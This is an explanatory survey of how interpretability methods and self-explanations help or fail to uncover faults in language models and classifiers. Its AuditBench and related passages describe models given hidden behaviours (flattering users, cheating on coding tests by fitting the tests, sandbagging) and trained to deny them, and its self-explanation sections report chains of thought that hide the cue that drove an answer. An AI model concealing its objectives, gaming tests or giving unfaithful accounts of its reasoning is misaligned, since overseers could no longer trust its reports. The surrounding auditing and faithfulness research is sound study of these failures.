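Single units of a network are usually hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People found these features considerably easier to interpret than units. The researchers estimated each feature's effect on the model's output by replacing the feature's value with the one it has in a paired sentence. For example, they could give the model "The teacher", insert a feature's value from "The teachers", and measure how far its prediction shifted from "is" to "are". A circuit is made up of the features with the largest effects and the connections between them.

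They applied this to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb next. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Others detected the boundary of the relative clause and helped to carry this information to the clause's end, where a third group made singular or plural verbs more likely. The model handled phrases such as "near the cars" similarly. This again looks like sound reasoning, but the circuit that the researchers inspected closely, which they kept small so that they could label all 86 of its parts, accounted for only about 21% of the model's performance on the task. The model may have done something less sensible to achieve the rest.

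Marks and colleagues then looked for a shortcut in a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. They had chosen training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so a test set from the same source could not have shown which one the classifier used. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4%. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task.

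| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The groups in the last column are male and female professors and male and female nurses. The repair worked well. It needed no examples of female professors or male nurses, although the researchers used such examples to measure the result. They knew about the shortcut because they had created it. With their method, the person inspecting the features does not need to know in advance which shortcut to look for, but gender is an obvious thing to suspect in a classifier of professors and nurses.

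### Removing what looks irrelevant

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) had earlier asked crowd workers to make similar judgements. Each of its classifiers had 30 features, and each feature responded to certain short phrases. The workers saw each feature's phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for those that activated it more. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". In a sentiment classifier, this feature should support a positive answer. Something would be wrong if the classifier used it as evidence for a negative one, or if a classifier that sorted products into categories used it.

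The classifier computes its probabilities as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b),

where f lists the values of the features, W holds the weight of each feature for each answer, b is a constant for each answer, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Q is a grid of ones that multiplies W entry by entry. To disable a feature, the researchers set its column in Q to zero, and they then retrained only the final step on the original data. They report that people using this method improved classifiers trained on biased data and on data unlike the test set.

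An important risk of the method is that workers judge whether a feature looks relevant, not whether the model relies on it. For example, a word cloud for one of Pythia-70M's clause-boundary features might contain "that" and "near", and a worker asked whether it favoured "is" or "are" would probably answer "neither". Disabling the feature would then damage a sound part of the model. Workers can also keep a faulty feature because its words look sensible, as might have happened with "sternlight" and "netcom".

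Agreement between workers gives only limited protection against mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues' workers removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these. But people who share a mistaken expectation about how a model should reason will make the same errors. Disabling a feature because it detects one bad phrase may also remove useful phrases, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one feature of this kind of network may detect several different phrases.

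A developer should therefore test each removal. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide, since removing the header words lowered accuracy on newsgroup posts but raised it on web pages. Data from another source provides a better test. If none is available, the developer can run invariance tests that change only the supposedly irrelevant feature.

### Shortcuts in current language models

Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, and researchers demonstrated them on models much smaller than current ones. The shortcuts of larger models may also be harder to see in a list of words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about spurious correlations between syntax and subject domain in language models. For example, if most questions of the form "Where is X located?" in the training data were about geography, a model might learn to treat any sentence with that structure as a geography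 question, whatever its words mean. Scores for single words would be unlikely to reveal this shortcut, because it depends on the sentence's structure rather than on any one word. A developer could test for it by replacing the words while keeping the structure, and by asking the same question in a different form.

Researchers found several known faults in language models by testing only the models' answers, without explanations. These faults include BERT's reliance on word overlap, higher toxicity scores for African-American Vernacular English, and more recent problems with negation and reordered multiple-choice options. Zhou and colleagues studied negation inside models in 2026, after such tests had shown the errors.

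## Finding faults that nobody suspected

When researchers use an explanation to find a fault in a model, they have often suspected the fault already. Lu and Datta set out to study word order, and Marks and colleagues had planted the gender shortcut that they later removed. McCoy and colleagues had shown that models rely on word overlap before Han and colleagues looked for it in influential training examples. In these cases a developer could have tested for the fault directly, so the explanation may add little. A few findings do seem to have been unexpected, such as BERT's response to the form of BoolQ questions. But researchers rarely publish explanations in which they noticed nothing, so the published successes don't show how often explanations miss a fault.

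### Planted faults in image classifiers

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The researchers wanted to find out whether explanations would reveal this.

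They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a signal in the training images of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to new images. They counted the model as faulty if this changed its answer to the class with the planted signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every signal did so less than 10% of the time.

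They tested four feature attribution methods, influence functions, and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. To compare heat maps, they used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and scores over 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four attribution methods for hand X-rays.

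| Heat maps compared | Meaning of a high score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on an image with the signal, and a map marking only the signal | The method shows the fault to someone who examines the right image | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models on ordinary images | The method gives no warning to someone who has only ordinary images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Sound model on an image with the signal, and a map marking only the signal | The method raises a false alarm | 0.46–0.61 | – |

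The methods could show the tag but not the blur. They also highlighted the tag fairly strongly for models that did not use it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal. By their own scale, however, only guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, produced similar maps for the two models. The maps from the other three methods differed between the two models, but an engineer with no sound model for comparison would still not know how to interpret them.

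Their user study is better evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
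|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point, so calling them "ineffective" is slightly too harsh. But that median was neutral, and a neutral rating would not stop anyone from using the model.

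Prior knowledge matters partly because people who have it know where to look. A heat map can mark a tag only in an image that has one, and TCAV tests only the concepts people supply. Adebayo and colleagues also tried ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

### From images to text

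All of these experiments used images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts and found that a method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the data. Those tests involved no readers.

Some of the results probably carry over. A single word such as "Posting" in the newsgroup headers resembles the tag, while word overlap and review length are more like the blur.

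The problem of choosing inputs certainly carries over. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, so a developer who examined explanations for ten randomly chosen posts would have a 92% chance of including at least one with the word. For a shortcut that occurs in 1% of texts, the chance would be 10%, and the developer would need about 300 texts for a 95% chance. Looking only at the model's errors may not help, because a shortcut usually gives the right answer on data like the training set.

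### How readers explain faults away

A developer who looks at the right input may still accept what the explanation shows. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Each participant used either SHAP or a type of model whose workings can be plotted directly, and answered questions that pointed towards the problems.

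On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying a problem. Only four identified the problem with age. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were just as willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready to deploy. One approved of its higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely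 to inherit. More experienced participants were less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

These studies used tables of data, and finding faults may be harder with text. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, argue that people understand language by intuition and fill the gaps in an explanation with what they know about language. A reader may believe an inaccurate explanation because it sounds right, or find a reason to keep their expectations when an accurate one conflicts with them. A developer who makes the second mistake overlooks a real fault, as may have happened with the names "sternlight" and "netcom".

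Sevastjanova and El-Assady's position paper has no new experiments, but it cites a finding by Lai and Tan that even random heat maps can increase people's trust in a model's predictions. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools. Sevastjanova and El-Assady want explanations to be complete so that readers have no gaps to fill, but a complete explanation of a large model would be unreadable.

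### Checking an impression on many inputs

Readers also generalize too quickly. In one film review, SHAP gives "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of –0.02. A reader might conclude from these two scores that the model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, relies heavily on very positive words and ignores stop words (common words such as "for" and "the"). *ExSum* turns such impressions into rules that a program can check on many sentences. Each rule specifies the words it covers and the range in which their scores should fall.

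Three measures describe how good a rule is. Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to, and validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the rule's range. Sharpness is roughly the probability that a random word's score falls outside that range. It matters because a wide enough range makes any rule valid.

| Words | Range of scores | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
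| At least as positive as "memorable" | 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| At least as positive as "memorable" | –0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| Stop words | –0.05 to 0.05 | 47.5% | 64% | – |

The impression about positive words was almost entirely wrong, and over a third of the stop words had non-negligible scores. Stop words tended to push the model towards "positive". The researchers attribute this to a bias against ungrammatical sentences. SHAP hides words, and when it hides stop words the sentence becomes ungrammatical, so the model scores it more negatively. This bias could be a real fault that few people would have suspected, or it could matter only for the garbled sentences that SHAP creates. A developer could find out by testing the model on favourable reviews with grammatical mistakes.

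The researchers also imitated what people usually do by deriving rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. With ten explanations, only one of the rules they tried was valid more than 80% of the time. They did better by spending about three hours working with a large set of sentences, which produced nine rules that together were valid for 89.4% of the words in new sentences. But the rules' ranges were so wide that random scores would have fallen within them about three-quarters of the time.

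These rules describe an explanation method's scores, so they can be valid even if the method misrepresents the model. Someone also has to choose which properties of words to record, such as sentiment or part of speech, and the rules may not reveal a shortcut that depends on some other property.

### Expectations and comparisons

If developers write down what a sound model's scores should look like before seeing any, it is harder for them to decide later that a jump at age 38 makes sense. The rules in *ExSum* that were based on prior beliefs had low validity. Relying on such beliefs can therefore mislead someone trying to understand a model, but each failed expectation gives a developer looking for faults a deviation to investigate. *ExSum* tested only the rules, not whether people find more faults when they state their expectations first.

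Adebayo and colleagues' three differing heat maps suggest that comparing the model with a sound one would also help, but a developer who had a model known to be sound could often just use that one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to *Post hoc Explanations*, makes the opposite claim in its subtitle, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation method detect unknown spurious correlations.

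It is more practical to compare the model with itself before fine-tuning. The earlier version may have faults of its own, but the comparison can isolate what the fine-tuning changed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Minder and colleagues in which a language model compared another model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The investigating model identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than investigators that could only question the other model.

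### Automated investigators

Automating the search for faults avoids some limits of human patience. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or criticizing proposed AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

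The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

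A sparse autoencoder helped considerably in one case, where it showed features related to AI governance. The investigator found the bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But two of the tools that generated prompts each led to success in 15 of 16 runs. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming. Like Kaur and colleagues' participants, the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence, and it kept asking general questions about code.

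Sheshadri and colleagues report that in one such exercise, a 2025 study, three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective. In another study, models' answers alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

Investigators in these exercises know that there is something to find, whereas developers usually don't. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. The choice of which models to test can make detection easier still. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested its method only on models that showed their behaviour in over half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. The method worked on all seven models that met these criteria, which were fixed in advance.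 Six others were excluded because they did not show their behaviour strongly enough.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and a second language model picks out unexpected ones. CHIVE then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

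A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. CHIVE is good evidence that an automatic search can find unsuspected faults, but it finds them by testing the model's answers, not by reading its internals. What counts as unexpected also depends on the second model, so the search may miss faults that both models share.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that read a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, could help another language model predict which edits would change a behaviour. None of the tools helped for either of the two models examined in the main tests. The tools often described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected them. For one tool, the causal link appeared in the output for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

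This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such tools to confirm a cause. It is less informative about discovering one, because the predictor was given each proposed edit instead of having to come up with it. A tool that only drew attention to the names "max" and "min" could still have helped a developer who had not thought of them, since the developer could rename the inputs and rerun the model.

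## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A developer can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply will usually sound reasonable, whatever caused the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to the way companies train the models. A model first learns to imitate a huge amount of human writing, which is full of explanations, and then learns from human feedback to write responses that people approve of. Neither kind of training checks an explanation against the computation that produced the answer.

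The gap between plausibility and faithfulness matters even more for self-explanations than for heat maps. Grammar is one of the worst cases, because many textbooks state that a verb agrees with its subject. Suppose a model completes "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short" with "are". If asked why, it will probably reply that "surgeons" is plural. It could give the same reply if it had relied on the word's position rather than its grammatical number.

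Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, with no separate information about how it reached the answer. The explanation could still be accurate, because while writing it the model can use many of the internal values it computed when it processed the question. It could in principle learn to report on those values, but only experiments can show whether models do.

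### Inserting a cue

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the basic test in 2023. The researcher records a model's answer, adds a cue, such as an extra word, to the input, and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, so the researcher checks whether the new explanation mentions the cue. If it does not, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from natural language inference. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".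 The new answer is correct and the reason is good, so nobody who read only the second response would suspect that an irrelevant adjective had changed the answer.

The inserted word may have made the model give more weight to the sweeping. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for their test in general. The explanation would then be incomplete but not false, and a developer would still miss that the answer depends on the colour of the building. The model might also have changed its answer after any small edit. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Before attributing a change to a particular cue, a developer should repeat the original prompt and try other harmless insertions in the same place.

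Other cues hint at which answer to give. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used them to test chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one version, the first option was correct in all of the prompt's worked examples, and in another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer and wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the cue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues for the same kind of omission in models trained to reason before answering.

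Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With "plausible" as option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Both explanations are about football, but the model's choice seems to have depended more on the letter.

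Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognize such a cue, in which case nobody should expect its explanation to mention it. This is a fair defence against a charge of concealment. But someone looking for faults still needs to know about the cue, and self-explanations will miss shortcuts that the model does not recognize.

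A chain of thought can also fail as an explanation if the answer doesn't depend on it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting the chain short, adding a mistake to it, or replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written steps. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) call the answer's dependence on the explanation causal faithfulness, and distinguish it from whether the explanation correctly describes the decision. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but could still correctly describe the decision.

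### Counting irrelevant mentions

A model could pass the basic test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, since it would then never omit the cue. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask whether explanations mention influential cues *more often* than cues that had no effect. They measure a cue's influence by how far it shifts the model's probabilities P to new values Q:

influence = ½ Σ |P(y) – Q(y)|,

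where the sum runs over the possible answers y. For "greyish", the influence is 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score, the correlational counterfactual test, is the correlation over many examples between this influence and whether the explanation mentions the cue (1 if it does, 0 if not).

In 2025 they added a simpler version for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It records only whether the answer changed. Let a be the number of cues that changed the answer and were mentioned, b the number that changed it and were not mentioned, c the number that had no effect but were mentioned, and d the number that had no effect and were not mentioned. The score is

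φ = (ad – bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The table applies it to two imaginary models. For each model, 20 of 100 cues changed the answer.

| Model | Mentions among the 20 cues that changed the answer | Mentions among the 80 that did not | Influential cues mentioned | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Wordy | 18 | 72 | 90% | 0 |

For the selective model, φ = (12 × 72 – 8 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800/1,600 = 0.5. The wordy model scores higher on the basic test, but it mentions 90% of the cues whether they matter or not, so its explanations carry no information about which cues matter.

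This happened with real explanations. When the cue changed Llama-2-70B's answer, its explanation omitted the cue 29.3% of the time on natural language inference and 24.1% on common-sense questions. By that measure, the common-sense explanations were slightly more faithful. But their correlation was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 for natural language inference, apparently because the common-sense explanations repeated large parts of the question.

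One weakness of the correlation is that it depends on how many cues are influential. Suppose the selective model still mentions 60% of influential cues and 10% of the others, but only 20 cues in 1,000 change its answer. Its score falls from 0.5 to 0.22, although its explanations are no less accurate. Random words often have little effect. On one task in the 2025 study, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, which compares the two rates of mention directly, using explanations of different lengths from the same model.

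They applied these measures to 75 models and found that larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations. They warn that this may not hold where it matters most, when a model's real reason is one that people would disapprove of. On everyday questions, an accurate model's real reason is often also the most convincing one. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset, and concluded that people cannot generally trust self-explanations.

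### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object more broadly that all these tests measure whether a model is self-consistent, because they compare its outputs with each other. One process inside the model could produce the answer and another the explanation, and the explanation could agree with the answer without describing how the model reached it. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same property.

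They accept that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, so a failed test still counts against an explanation. They object mainly to treating a pass as proof of faithfulness. The objection is also weaker if faithfulness only concerns which features of the input affect the answer, because inserting a cue tests this. The word "greyish" changed Qwen's answer, and we can see that the explanation left this out without knowing the model's internals.

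Parcalabescu and Frank try to get closer to the model's internals by calculating Shapley values for the words of the input twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and comparing the two sets. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, object that Shapley values require running the model on unnatural inputs, and use activation patching instead. They run the model on an ordinary input and on an altered one that should have a different answer. They then copy internal values from the ordinary run into the altered run, one position and layer at a time, to see which ones restore the original output. The explanation gets a high score if the same positions and layers matter for both it and the answer. Models with instruction training tended to score higher than models without it. On natural language inference, for example, the 9-billion-parameter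 version of Gemma 2 scored 41 with instruction training and 26 without.

Neither method evaluates what the explanation states, so both can miss a false explanation. Suppose a model chooses "are" because of "surgeons" and then writes that "surgeons" is singular. The explanation would be false even if it and the answer depended on the same word and the same layers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, respond to the dispute by evaluating the tests of faithfulness themselves. They edit a model to make two versions, one that treats Rihanna as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation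 higher than the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava use the term "causal diagnosticity" for the share of pairs in which a test does this, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

The table shows some of their results for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrasing means rewording the start of a chain of thought and checking whether the answer stays the same.

| Test of faithfulness | Simple facts, Qwen | Simple facts, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
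|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the chain with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Comparing Shapley values | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Inserting a random word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the seven tests beat guessing for both models on all four tasks. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, none was significantly better than guessing for either model. These results mostly support Parcalabescu and Frank's doubts about the tests.

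The zeros for inserting a word are misleading, however. That test gives only a pass or a fail, and most random words do not change the answer, so both explanations in a pair will usually pass, and the formula counts a tie as a miss. Replacing the chain with dots scored 0.82 for Qwen when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in probability, but 0.008 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. The zeros therefore show that a yes-or-no test cannot rank two explanations of a single answer, but they are poor evidence about a correlation over thousands of cues.

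This approach also depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. They checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for simple facts, but less than half the time in a task about analogies, so scores on that task are weak evidence of how good the tests are. In November 2026, Sun still described validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

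### Predicting what a model will do

Cue tests become less informative as models improve, because a strong model is less likely to follow a bad hint. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes that a score that penalizes only unmentioned answer changes can look nearly perfect merely because few answers change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by measuring simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

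They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two details. It did this once with only the first model's original answer and once with the explanation as well. The measure is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation – accuracy without) / (1 – accuracy without).

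If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30% of the predictor's errors. This is a net figure, because explanations can correct some predictions and spoil others. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

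Still, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued, and explained that it would not intervene when both options would kill the same number of people. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle it gave was reasonable, and only the second case showed that the model did not follow it.

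An explanation can also improve predictions of a model's behaviour without identifying its cause. If the explanation is full of hedges, a predictor may guess that a small change to the input would reverse the answer, without learning which detail mattered. Better predictions are therefore good evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the reasons they give are the real ones.

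### Reports about a model's own state

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, reached a more negative conclusion about a different kind of self-explanation. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each action, they rated how aversive their current state was on a scale from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain", although it had no effect on the task.

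After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in every model. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the models' situation had not improved. The description produced the effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. An explicit instruction to ignore such wording did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

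Szeider acknowledges that the wording might change an internal state that the ratings faithfully track. Either way, the ratings are a bad guide to progress on the task. This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who studied reasons that refer to details of a question, such as a patient's age. An observer can check those reasons by changing the details. A rating of strain refers to no such details, so an observer can't check it this way. A developer should treat a model's report that it is "confident" about a point of grammar more like Szeider's ratings.

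### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve explanations through training. They inserted cues into questions and rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned a cue that had changed its answer, or left out a cue that had not. They computed the reward from the model's own behaviour, because a cue that influences one model may not influence another.

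The correlation φ rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 for the two models that Cheah and colleagues trained, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It reached 0.691 on types of question left out of the training. Cheah and colleagues also checked the models for tricks, such as copying long stretches of the prompt, and report finding none.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. The models became good at this, with a correlation of over 0.66 between their replies and the truth, but they still struggled to mention the cues when asked to explain their answers. Information about an influence can therefore be available to a model without appearing in its explanations, so asking directly about a suspected cue may be more useful than asking for reasons. However, these models were trained to answer such questions,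 and an ordinary model may not answer them as well.

Training on one kind of cue transferred little to other kinds. Llama showed some transfer from random words to phrases that suggest the user's opinion, but not in the other direction, and Qwen showed none that the researchers could replicate. This makes the method less useful for finding unsuspected faults, because a developer who trains a model to mention inserted adjectives can't assume that it will also mention a shortcut it learned from its original training data. Siegel and colleagues had also warned that a model could raise its score by learning to mention only adjectives and adverbs, the kinds of word that such tests insert.

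### Putting internal activity into words

A natural language autoencoder tries to describe a model's internal state without asking the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026, and Šekrst and Geld describe how it works. It starts from an activation, the list of numbers h that a model has computed at one position in a text and one layer. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a short English description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h. The quality of the reconstruction is

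1 – (average of ‖h – ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h – h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has helped researchers find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. In another exercise, an automated investigator used these descriptions to identify the cause of a deliberately planted fault without seeing the training data.

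Šekrst and Geld object that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The claim about bad news could be false, and the score would hardly change as long as the wording led to a similar list of numbers.

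Some of Anthropic's own results support them. Removing true claims about the input text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims on a related subject also helped. Descriptions contained invented details at about the same rate throughout training. The researchers did not run the removal test on claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims a developer would most want to check.

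The usual way to check a description is to intervene on the model. When descriptions indicated that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the state is a "plan" or a "belief". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is good advice for ordinary behaviour but hard to follow for a hidden objective, because there may be no independent way to find out the truth.

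The objection applies to grammar. A description such as "the subject is plural" might correctly identify what an activation represents even if the model doesn't use that information to predict the verb. Similarly, BERT probably represented grammatical information that it didn't use on HANS.

### What self-explanations reveal about grammar

A researcher can test how well a model handles subject-verb agreement by comparing the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are" after the start of a sentence, or by asking it which is correct. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that asking the model cannot replace measuring the probabilities.

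Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's replies at least reflect its own probabilities. The replies and the probabilities both gave accurate results for the 21 open models in the study. But a comparison with a second model whose knowledge was nearly identical showed that a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than expected if it had no special access to them. Mayne and colleagues made a less strict comparison, with explanations by other models. This may partly explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about self-knowledge, though their tasks were also very different.

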